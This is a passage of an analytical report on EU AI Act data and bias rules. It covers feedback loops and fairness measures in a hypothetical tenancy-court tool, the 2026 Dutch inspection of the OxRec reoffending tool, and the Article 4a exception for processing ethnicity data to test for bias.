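A tool that learns from new rulings may learn from rulings its own advice influenced. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures.

Take a common type of tenancy case in which judges working alone order eviction 55% of the time. The tool suggests eviction in all of these cases because it is the likeliest outcome. If one in three of the judges who would have decided otherwise follows the suggestion, the eviction rate becomes:

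55% + (45% ÷ 3) = 70%

Retraining the tool on these rulings raises its estimated probability of eviction from 55% to 70%, although neither the tenants nor the law has changed. Judges may find the higher figure more persuasive and follow the tool more often, which would raise the estimate again at the next retraining.

The company can measure this effect if the courts agree to hide the suggestion in a random tenth of cases until the judge has ruled. If the eviction rate were 55% in those cases and 70% in the others, the difference of 15 percentage points would show the tool's influence. The company could then train only on rulings that judges made without seeing a suggestion. The courts would need to record whether the judge had seen one, and the company would need to arrange this before release.

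If the company froze the tool and trained a new version each year, Article 15(4) would probably not apply, even though the same feedback loop could develop more slowly. Article 10(2)(f) covers that case because it requires providers to pay particular attention to data in which outputs influence future inputs.

### No definition, measure or threshold

A provider could meet all of these requirements and still not know whether its data are good enough, because the Act does not define bias. Meding cites one survey that sorts bias into 21 categories and another that uses five. A 2021 definition from the European Commission refers to systematic and repeatable errors that create "unfair outcomes", but does not specify which outcomes are unfair.

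Article 10 also does not specify a fairness measure. The company could compare groups by how often the tool suggests eviction, or by its error rate among tenants who kept their homes. As the COMPAS dispute showed, a tool can do well on one measure and badly on another. Article 10 sets no threshold either, so the company cannot tell from the text whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable or a gap of ten is too large.

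The bodies drafting European standards have had trouble filling this gap. Davenport (2025) presented outlines of the draft standards on data and bias in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, as head of the working group responsible for them. The section on measuring bias carried the note "help welcomed". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes two questions as pressing, namely which biases in data lead to discriminatory models and what evidence shows that a provider has done enough to find and correct them.

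### Why a statistical gap does not prove discrimination

Point (f) refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but that law does not supply the missing threshold. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) studied how the Court of Justice and national courts handle evidence of discrimination, and found very few fixed rules. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how much disadvantage is too much, an approach the paper calls "contextual equality".

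Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected trait, whether or not it is intended. A clear example would be if the tenancy tool used ethnicity as an input and suggested eviction more readily for minority tenants. A gap in eviction rates alone would not prove direct discrimination, since the gap might have another cause, and direct discrimination can occur without a gap.

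Indirect discrimination is harder to recognise, because the rule or practice looks neutral. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example based on an audit of the Dutch student finance agency. An algorithm looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home, using their type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. Any of these could be a proxy for ethnicity.

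According to Wachter and colleagues, a claimant has to show three things:

- a particular harm has occurred or is likely to occur;
- the harm significantly affects a protected group;
- the harm is disproportionate compared with what happens to others in a similar situation.

The burden of proof then shifts to the other side, which can refute the claim or justify the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means. Even a large, well-documented gap can therefore be lawful.

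The words "in a similar situation" cause much of the difficulty for a statistical test. Suppose the company runs its tool on 1,000 contested cases:

| Cases in which the tool suggests eviction | Minority tenants | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' arrears or more | 130 of 200 (65%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Less than six months' arrears | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All cases | 150 of 300 (50%) | 230 of 700 (33%) |

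Overall, the tool suggests eviction for half of the minority tenants and a third of the others. Among tenants with similar arrears, the rate is the same for both groups.

For such cases, Wachter and colleagues propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people who receive the bad outcome with its share of those who do not, first overall and then among people who are alike in relevant ways. Minority tenants make up 39% of those for whom the tool suggests eviction and 24% of the rest. This disparity disappears when tenants with similar arrears are compared. Minority tenants make up 50% of both groups among tenants with long arrears, and 17% of both among those with short arrears.

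This clears the tool only if arrears are the right thing to hold constant. They probably are, since the case is about unpaid rent. If the company had compared tenants within each neighbourhood, the gap might have disappeared only because neighbourhood closely tracks ethnicity. Choosing what makes two tenants comparable is a legal judgment, and the formula gives a result even when the choice is bad. Wachter and colleagues therefore offer the measure as evidence for judges to interpret, not as a test of legality.

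The law also protects different traits in different areas of life. The EU's directive on racial equality covers goods and services as well as employment, while the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. A landlord who refused disabled tenants might therefore breach national law without breaching either directive. It is also doubtful whether these directives apply to a judge's ruling in a private tenancy dispute, rather than to the landlord's own conduct. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects more traits and binds public bodies, though only when they apply EU law. A provider does not have to resolve these questions before examining its data, because point (f) separately covers harm to fundamental rights.

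Discrimination by software is also harder for its victims to notice. Wachter and colleagues contrast it with a rule that only people above a certain height may become pilots. Anyone can see that rule and work out that it excludes more women than men. A tenant who receives an eviction order will not know what the tool suggested for other tenants. They also cite a Hungarian case in which a public housing system could be divided into separate policies and each one judged. Nobody can divide a large trained model that way, so statistical evidence is more necessary.

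Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023) conclude in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that lawyers and computer scientists both leave value judgments unstated. For a court tool, this can lead to a conflict between the provider's fairness measure and discrimination law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, using an example from hiring, that a person overseeing an AI system must apply the law and is not bound by the provider's measure. A judge using the tenancy tool could likewise find a suggestion discriminatory even if the tool had passed every test the company set.

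### The arguments for and against open wording

The best argument for leaving a fixed threshold out of Article 10 is that the acceptable gap between groups depends on the harm. A gap of five percentage points in suggested evictions is more serious than the same gap in suggested hearing dates. Wachter and colleagues add that it matters whether the gap affects a minority and whether it continues an older injustice in the country concerned. If the EU fixed a threshold, developers would build it into their software, and judges would lose some of their power to decide what equality requires.

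Open wording also allows a provider to balance data quality against privacy. *PETLP* argues that Article 10(3) permits differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. On this reading, the provider must document how much noise it added and show that the model still performs well enough. A literal duty to keep data free of errors might rule the technique out. The open wording is therefore useful for tenancy files, which can reveal debts and illness.

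The main objection is that a provider can choose the measure that makes its product look best. Although Wachter and colleagues defend flexible law, they acknowledged this danger and warned of "runaway subjectivity" that would favour would-be discriminators. Meding calls choosing measures in this way "fairness hacking". In the tenancy example, the company could truthfully report that its tool treats tenants with equal arrears alike, and leave out the difference between 50% and 33%. A less honest company could try one comparison after another until it found one that showed no gap.

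Vague duties are also hard to enforce. One expert in *AIReg-Bench* thought a system failed many of Article 10's requirements but did not give it the lowest score, because the article has "few brightline requirements". This is only one person's assessment, but a regulator deciding whether to fine a provider could face the same doubt. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that an outside auditor would need a large random sample or the full data set to check whether data are representative, and that disclosure rules often require neither.

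Vague duties don't necessarily make compliance easier for honest developers either. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of practitioners who work on data quality, quotes one who is asked to "show that your training data meets quality and compliance requirements". Someone in that position at the tenancy company could assemble every record described above and still not know whether the records were enough.

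Meding also criticises the Act for treating AI largely as a matter of product safety, a problem that more precise wording in Article 10 would not fix. This approach places most duties on the provider, who may not know exactly how courts will use the system. The Act deals mainly with bias from the data and less with bias from the design of the algorithm. A tenant harmed by a biased suggestion may still have to rely on ordinary discrimination law, under which discrimination is difficult to prove.

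On balance, the arguments against a universal threshold outweigh those for it, because no single number could suit both evictions and hearing dates. There is much less reason to oppose a common set of statistics. Regulators could require every provider to report the same few figures, including the raw gap between groups and the gap among comparable people, and to justify whom it treated as comparable. Wachter and colleagues proposed conditional demographic disparity for roughly this purpose. The tenancy company would then have to publish the 50% and 33% figures with its explanation about arrears, and a court could decide whether to accept that explanation.

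## February 2026: the Dutch inspection of the OxRec reoffending tool

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that the probation service had been miscalculating people's risk of reoffending since 2018. The service's tool, OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool), used weights derived from data on Swedish prisoners, and two of its inputs were probably proxies for ethnicity. The service had also built the wrong formulas into its own software. It stopped using OxRec the day the report came out.

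### How probation staff used the tool

Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands: Reclassering Nederland, the Salvation Army and a foundation for people with addictions. They advise prosecutors and judges on a person's circumstances and on conditions, such as treatment or a ban on entering an area, that might prevent new offences. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, staff had to complete OxRec each time they gave such advice, and they completed it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

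Staff answered 13 questions about the person's sex, age, time in detention, current and earlier violent offences, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol use, drug use and mental health. The software then gave the probability of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one and two years. For any new offence, a probability below 30% was "low" and one of 50% or more was "high". For violence the cut-offs were 10% and 30%.

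OxRec is a Cox regression, a method that the statistician David Cox developed in the 1970s to estimate patients' chances of survival. Each answer adds a weight to the person's total or subtracts one. In the model for violent offences, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. The standard Cox formula turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 − S^(e^total)

S is the share of people with a total of zero who have not reoffended by the end of the period. If S were 0.80, someone with a total of zero would have a 20% probability of reoffending, and drug misuse alone would raise it to 29%.

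### Swedish weights for Dutch suspects

Researchers at the University of Oxford published the model in 2016, after fitting it to data on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service used it for prisoners, but also for offenders outside prison and for suspects who had not been convicted.

Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. The developers used records on 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden and close to that of COMPAS in Broward County. The model also greatly overestimated how many people would reoffend. The Dutch group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, yet fewer of them reoffended.

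The developers responded by recalibrating the model, multiplying everyone's predicted probability by the same factor. If a model predicted 40% on average and only 30% of people reoffended, the factor would be 0.75. This corrects the average prediction but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If having a job reduced reoffending twice as much in the Netherlands as in Sweden, the recalibrated model would still give it the Swedish weight.

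The service also defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the developers. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. So a father at home with toddlers received a weight that the developers had estimated for people in paid work. PATTERN, the American prison tool, had a similar mismatch. The developers acknowledged that the changed definitions and differences between the two populations may have contributed to the weaker Dutch results.

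Seena Fazel, one of the developers, rejected the criticism that OxRec relies on old Swedish data. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he replied that his team had revised and adapted the model for Dutch prisoners and people on probation. The team did match the overall level of risk to Dutch records, but the relative importance of each answer still comes from the Swedish data.

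### How the developers removed migration background

The original model had 15 inputs. The Dutch version left out migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis.

The service dropped migration background because using it would have treated people differently by ethnicity, which Article 1 of the Dutch constitution forbids. The developers gave every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background instead of refitting the model without that factor. They used this figure because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background.

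Suppose the weight was 0.40, a number invented for this example. Everyone then receives 0.3075 × 0.40 = 0.123. A person with a migration background gets 0.277 less than in the original model, and anyone else gets 0.123 more. Since everyone receives the same amount, the weight no longer affects how people rank against each other.

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid objects that this technique suits calculations about a whole population, such as a validation, but causes errors for individuals. It says the developers should have refitted the model, because a regression estimates all its weights together. Each weight measures the effect of one input while the other inputs stay the same, so removing an input changes what the remaining weights should be.

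Refitting has a cost that the inspectorate does not discuss. Suppose the weight for a poor neighbourhood was 0.30, and that 60% of people in poor neighbourhoods have a migration background, compared with 20% elsewhere. If the developers refitted the model without migration background, the neighbourhood weight would rise to roughly:

0.30 + 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.46

The new model would predict better, but only because neighbourhood partly acts as a proxy for the missing trait. Keeping the old weights and giving everyone the same constant for that trait avoids this. The developers' treatment of migration background is therefore defensible. Retraining the model, as the inspectorate recommends, could worsen the proxy problem unless the service also tests the remaining inputs.

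The case for leaving out severe mental illness is much weaker. The developers left it out because the Dutch data contained no information on it, so the tool treated everyone as if they had no such illness. Staff could not enter psychosis even when they knew of it, and the tool therefore underestimated these people's risk. Fazel told NL Times that the effect was probably minimal, because no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have such a condition. That is true of the average effect, but 3% of the 43,500 assessments made each year is still about 1,300.

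### Neighbourhood and income as probable proxies

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity and so lead to ethnic profiling. Neither the probation service nor the minister responsible at the time addressed this objection. The service replied that the Dutch version included no question about ethnicity, and the minister said that the score selected people by socio-economic status.

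Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service had done nothing since then to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. The inspectorate relied on a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rather than running its own proxy test. The framework lists neighbourhood and income level as probable proxies for race or nationality. An organisation may use such inputs only if they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without neighbourhood and income level, so the inspectorate considered their use unlawful.

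The service had calculated that the neighbourhood score changed a person's estimated probability of reoffending by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. If so, the score did little harm to most people, but also added too little accuracy to justify the risk of discrimination. The effect of income is unknown.

Jessica Westerik, the director of Reclassering Nederland, said that the service had taken the 2020 warning very seriously and that there was enough scientific evidence at the time to treat both factors as relevant, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Evidence that poorer people reoffend more often would support treating the factors as relevant, but it would not show how much they improve the predictions of a model that already includes work, education and criminal history.

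The probation service had no figures on OxRec's errors by ethnic group, so the size and even the direction of any ethnic bias are unknown. The reviews of PATTERN did include such figures for that tool.

### Three errors in the software

The Dutch version has separate formulas for prisoners and for everyone else. When the service built OxRec into its own system, it made three mistakes:

- It swapped the two formulas, which made the probability too low for prisoners and too high for people who were not in prison.
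- It treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they were not in prison. Because it had also swapped the formulas, these people received the right one by accident.
- In the model for any new offence, it entered 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the weight for drug misuse, which made drug users' risk too low.

The third error, though small, could change a person's category. With the standard Cox formula, a drug user whose probability should have been 50% would get 48% and be rated "medium" instead of "high".

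Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid examined the program code, its version history and the design documents, and concluded that all three errors dated from 2018. The Dutch validation could not have revealed them, because the developers tested their published model and had no part in writing the service's software. The AUC of 0.68 was therefore measured on a model that staff never used.

The service could have found the swap by comparing its predictions with actual reoffending. By 2020 it had two years of outcomes for the first people it had scored, and the comparison would probably have shown that prisoners reoffended more often than the software predicted. The service did not regularly validate the software this way.

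### What the inspectorate's simulation measured

To estimate the effect of these errors, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in total. For each one it calculated the probability correctly and then as the service's software did:

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
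| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate, in percentage points | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Average overestimate, in percentage points | 6.2 | 0.8 |

For any new offence, the largest errors exceeded 15 points. The errors for violence were smaller because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ less there.

The headline figure of 21% for any new offence is a share of combinations, not of people. In its annex on methods, the inspectorate mentions no weighting by how common each combination is. In a full list of combinations, every yes-or-no answer is "yes" half the time. If the list included severe mental illness, half of the combinations would have it, although Fazel puts its prevalence at 3% or less.

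The same problem affects the finding that most errors were underestimates. OxRec has four options for time in detention, and the swapped formulas lowered the risk for the three that are six months or longer. If each option appeared equally often, those three would make up 75% of the combinations, the same as the share with a probability that was too low. The match may be a coincidence. But if most of the people the service assesses are not in prison, overestimates could be more common in practice than underestimates.

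The inspectorate's baseline for a correct score was the published model with the Dutch recalibration, and apparently with both omitted inputs put back. The baseline and the service's own calculation both used the Swedish weights, so the 21% includes none of the error that those weights caused. Some of the deviations arose only because the service ignored migration background, as the constitution required.

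Public accounts did not make these distinctions. In its press release, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid said that the swap led to a wrong assessment of risk in about a quarter of recommendations. Dutch News reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which sounds like the share of its predictions that fail to come true, though the simulation did not test that share.

Fazel said that the inspectorate had overstated the problem. His team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference of about 1 percentage point. This may not contradict the inspectorate, which also found an average error of about 1 point for violent offences. For any new offence, it found an average error of about 5 points, or about 2 if overestimates and underestimates cancel out. An average of 1 point could therefore result from large errors in both directions.

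A better check would be for the service to rerun the answers it has stored since 2018 through the correct formulas. This would show how many real people received the wrong category, and who they were.

### Possible effects on advice and rulings

The inspectorate did not study whether the errors changed the service's advice or any court's decision. It found 97 published rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

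Staff could depart from the score if they gave reasons. Their final rating matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, but this figure does not measure how often the score changed their minds. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found reasons for concern in both the software and the training. The software showed staff the OxRec result and immediately asked for their own rating. A training podcast compared their unaided judgement to tossing a coin. It also suggested that staff who disagreed with a "low" result could check whether it was only one or two points from "medium". Staff who followed that advice could keep or abandon their own view because of a two-point error in the score.

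Westerik could not rule out that the tool had led to people being released too early or sentenced for too long, but thought it very unlikely. The state secretary for justice, A.C.L. Rutte, expressed regret in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). He wrote that nobody could establish afterwards whether staff would have given different advice, because their advice always rested on human judgement that cannot be reconstructed.

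That is a fair point about individual decisions, but it limits what the government can claim. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavy sentence because of an algorithm, and Rutte's successor, Claudia van Bruggen, answered no. If nobody can reconstruct the effect, the lack of known cases is very weak evidence that there were none. An internal memo, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), states that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

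### Whether a Cox regression is an AI system

The AI Act's data duties apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system. The probation service argued that it is not, because it does not keep learning during use. That does not exclude it, because under Article 3 an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that most machine learning systems now in use do not adapt either.

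The harder condition is that the system must infer from its input how to generate an output, such as a prediction. The inspectorate considers it met because the developers built OxRec by supervised learning on the Swedish records of who reoffended and when.

Bijlsma and colleagues examine two arguments against this. One is that the European Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. But no rule of thumb could reproduce what OxRec does with its 13 inputs.

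Their second argument is about who decides the model's structure. In a Cox regression, people choose the inputs and how they combine, and the program only estimates the weights. A neural network can learn without instructions that, for instance, young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. On this view, OxRec is statistics and the neural network is AI. But naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists usually call it machine learning. Whether people call a method statistics or AI seems to depend partly on their discipline. It is more useful to distinguish the two by purpose. People use classical statistics mainly to test explanations and machine learning to predict new cases, and OxRec's developers built it to predict.

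Both readings of "infer" have awkward consequences. A broad reading could bring many ordinary formulas under the Act, such as those used to predict which students will drop out, who will repay a loan or who will develop heart disease, though not all of them would be high-risk. Under a narrow one, software that can affect a person's freedom would fall outside the Act because its mathematics is old. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the choice to the Court of Justice of the EU. The inspectorate has the better argument about OxRec, since the Act names predictions as a typical output and lists reoffending assessments as high-risk in point 6(d).

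The inspectorate was less convincing when it excluded STATIC-99R, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The tool has ten items, including age, earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger. Most add 0 or 1 point, and a total of 6 or more means "high" risk. The inspectorate reasoned that people had devised these rules, so the tool does not infer anything. It excluded two related tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for the same reason.

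Yet researchers had chosen the items most strongly associated with new sexual offences in their data. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people, but Bijlsma and colleagues think the exclusion was meant for simple programs, such as one that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. If the inspectorate were right, a developer might be able to avoid the Act by rounding a regression's weights to whole points.

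The exclusion matters because STATIC-99R also has data problems. Its mostly North American data date from 1957 to 2007. A Dutch study using data from 1995 to 2002 found an AUC of 0.74 but did not check calibration, so it is unclear whether Dutch men with 6 points belong in the "high" category. The labels can also be confusing, because STATIC-99R's "high" starts at a probability of about 20%, while OxRec's starts at 50% for any new offence. Staff see STATIC-99R's points and category but no percentage. The inspectorate found no Dutch validation for STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007.

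### Which faults an Article 10 check would have caught

The inspectorate expects most of the Act's requirements to apply to OxRec only from August 2030, because it is an existing system. If Article 10 had applied in 2018, the probation service would probably have been the provider of the Dutch version, since it built the software and put it into service for a new group of people.

A competent Article 10 check would have caught the mismatch with the Swedish data. Assessing the data's suitability under point (e), or their representativeness under paragraph 3, would have shown the service that they include no Dutch people and no suspects. Writing down its assumptions under point (d) should also have exposed the 11 changed definitions. Point (h) covers gaps such as the missing information on severe mental illness.

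Point (f) would have required the service to examine neighbourhood and income, for instance with a proxy test. The service would then have had to decide whether any gain in accuracy justified keeping them.

Article 10's data checks would probably have missed the swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight. Both errors arose after training, so even perfect Swedish and Dutch records would not have prevented them. Article 10 also sets standards for testing data, but the accuracy of the finished system falls under Article 15. Someone could have caught the errors by working out 20 invented cases by hand from the published formulas, including both prisoners and others, and comparing the answers with the software's. The swap would have shown up in the first few cases. The service would need to repeat the test after every update.

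None of the inspectorate's findings concerns the labels. If the Swedish records contain label bias, the weights reflect it, and recalibrating the tool or correcting its software would not remove it. Point (d) would at least have required the service to state its assumptions about the labels.

### The pause and the plan to resume

The inspectorate told the service and the ministry about its first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until it paused the tool on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, staff would have completed it roughly 25,000 times between July and the pause. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, defended the delay, saying the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements that would protect the quality of its advice.

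During the pause, staff still estimate the risk of reoffending, using a structured questionnaire and their own judgement. Colleagues may review the result. This avoids the software errors, but staff judgement can be biased too, and the service had introduced OxRec partly to stop staff relying on gut feeling. The service did not pause STATIC-99R. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid considered a pause of that tool unnecessary given the inspectorate's conclusions.

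The ministry wants the service to resume using OxRec once it has made all the improvements, including a full check of the software. On 16 February the Salvation Army changed its entry in the Algorithm Register, the national register of government algorithms. The entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, lists the tool as "in development" and records that the Dutch validation is being repeated. It also includes a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law had required all along and the inspectorate had found missing.

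It is undecided whether the tool will keep neighbourhood and income as inputs. Van Bruggen told parliament in March that the service would remove inputs only if they led to unjustified distinctions between people, and agreed that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. She expected to report on the service's progress in autumn 2026.

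## 2024–2026: using data on ethnicity and other sensitive traits to test for bias

A provider cannot calculate a tool's error rates for an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, but EU law generally forbids organisations from processing data on ethnicity. In 2024 the AI Act created a narrow exception, Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and the providers of other systems.

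### The general ban

The ban comes from Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and covers "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a provider can compare error rates for men and women without relying on an exception.

Published statistics are a poor replacement for data on the people concerned. In van Bekkum's example, the student finance agency has to compare inputs such as distance from the parents' home with the ethnicity of the students themselves. Public figures on ethnicity by postcode describe everyone who lives in an area, and the students who receive a grant may be quite different.

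The GDPR lifts the ban if a person who is free to refuse gives explicit consent. A suspect may not feel free to refuse a probation officer who will soon advise the court. The GDPR also lifts the ban if a law authorises the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that did this for bias testing, a gap the AI Act filled.

### The conditions for providers of high-risk systems

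Article 4a, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the conditions of the 2024 text almost word for word. A provider may "exceptionally" process special categories of data to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g), but only as far as strictly necessary. It may not use this exception to improve a risk score's predictions by adding ethnicity.

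Van Bekkum interprets strict necessity through rulings of the Court of Justice. The provider needs a precise purpose and must choose the least intrusive method that works. For a company with a reoffending tool, "checking for bias" would probably be too vague. A better purpose would be to measure the false positive rate in two ethnic groups to within three percentage points. If the rate is around 30%, the number of people without a new arrest that the company needs in each group is:

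1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.03² ≈ 900

If the smaller group makes up 10% of the records and 60% of its members have no new arrest, a random sample of 15,000 people would contain about 900 such members. A company with 40,000 records would then have no good reason to collect everyone's ethnicity.

Article 4a(1) adds six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Van Bekkum points out that a provider needs some real sensitive data to make them representative, so they reduce the need for such data more than they remove it.
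- (b) The provider applies technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It could, for example, store ethnicity in a separate database that the training program cannot read.
- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access strictly.
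- (d) The provider does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them have access in any other way.
- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's records of processing explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same aim.

Conditions (d) and (e) are likely to cause the most practical problems. Read literally, (d) prevents a provider from giving the data to an outside auditor, so nobody independent could repeat the calculation. Van Bekkum thinks (d) rules out data-sharing platforms but still lets a provider receive data, at least in anonymised form, from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

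Condition (e) makes long-term monitoring difficult. For example, the American prison tool PATTERN increasingly overestimated Black men's risk over several years of releases. A European provider that deleted its data after the first test would have to collect ethnicity again to detect such a change. It could keep the table of results if no group in it was small enough to identify someone.

The provider also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. Van Bekkum thinks the most plausible ground is the legal obligation to examine data for bias. That obligation starts for court tools only in December 2027, but Article 4a already applies so that providers can prepare. Until then, a private company may have to rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground that gives people a right to object. If many people objected, the sample might no longer be representative.

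### Deployers and other systems

Article 4a(2) extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Under it, a probation service could test a tool it had bought, and a court could check whether its transcription program, which is not high-risk, makes more mistakes with speakers from some ethnic groups. The processing must still be strictly necessary and meet all six conditions, and the bias must be of the harmful kind that Article 10(2)(f) describes.

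This answers one of van Bekkum's main criticisms of the 2024 exception, that only the provider could process the sensitive data even though the deployer knows how people use the tool and whom it affects. Condition (d) still stops a probation service from sending its ethnicity records to the provider, but the service can calculate the error rates itself and send only those.

The new paragraph may even give deployers more freedom than providers. Van Bekkum reads the provider's exception as covering only bias in the training, validation and testing data, not bias from the algorithm's design or from how people use it. Paragraph 2 does not mention data sets, so a deployer could apparently examine the results of a tool in daily use for bias.

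Article 4a(2) expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so a deployer cannot cite it as a legal obligation under the GDPR. A probation service could buy a risk tool and never test it by ethnicity without breaching Article 4a.

### The argument over "strictly necessary"

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) extended the exception on the ground that systems outside the high-risk class can discriminate too. It also loosened the wording, and the final text tightened it again:

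| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | "Strictly necessary" | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Deployers, and providers of other systems | Not covered | "Necessary and proportionate" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Which parts of data protection law also apply | Its "provisions" | Its "safeguards" | Its "provisions" |

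Two data protection bodies responded in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias can harm far more people than the test does. But they wanted strict necessity restored for everyone and, for systems outside the high-risk class, the exception limited to cases where the possible harm was "sufficiently serious".

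The CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bars and law societies, also asked for a strict necessity standard. It objected to the word "safeguards" because a company might take it to mean that the rest of the GDPR did not apply.

The Council restored the strict necessity test in its position of 13 March, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Parliament did the same, though Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that both institutions kept "necessary and proportionate" for other systems. The final text is stricter than either position. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

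The data protection bodies got most of what they wanted, including an example in the recitals (software that scores applications for public permits or licences), but they did not get an explicit threshold of seriousness.

The word "strictly" probably matters less than the debate over it suggests. The Commission's proposal already included condition (a), so a provider would have had to show that other data were inadequate under either wording. The stricter test mainly limits how many people's data a provider may use and for how long.

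### Conviction records and police files

Article 4a does not cover criminal convictions, because they are not a special category of data. They fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which allows an organisation to process them only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. A company that tests a reoffending tool for ethnic bias needs ethnicity and conviction data about the same people, and Article 4a covers only the ethnicity data. If national law does not let the company hold conviction records, the justice ministry or probation service could run the test itself.

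When police, prosecutors and criminal courts process data to investigate offences, prosecute them or carry out sentences, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. A private company that trains a tool on the same records normally comes under the GDPR. An arrest record can therefore move from one set of rules to the other when it becomes training data. National law must allow that move, and because each country has written the directive into its own law, whether it is allowed may differ between countries.

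The directive has its own rule on ethnicity data, which requires strict necessity and does not list consent as a ground for processing. According to its recitals, the 2026 regulation is meant to comply with this rule. If the Commission's weaker wording had been adopted, a company might have faced a lower standard than a police force testing the same tool. This problem does not arise with tools for civil cases, such as tenancy disputes, because the GDPR applies to the court as well as the company.

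### Other ways to find out or estimate ethnicity

Article 4a does not specify how to obtain data on ethnicity. Each of the main methods introduces its own error, as the invented figures below illustrate.

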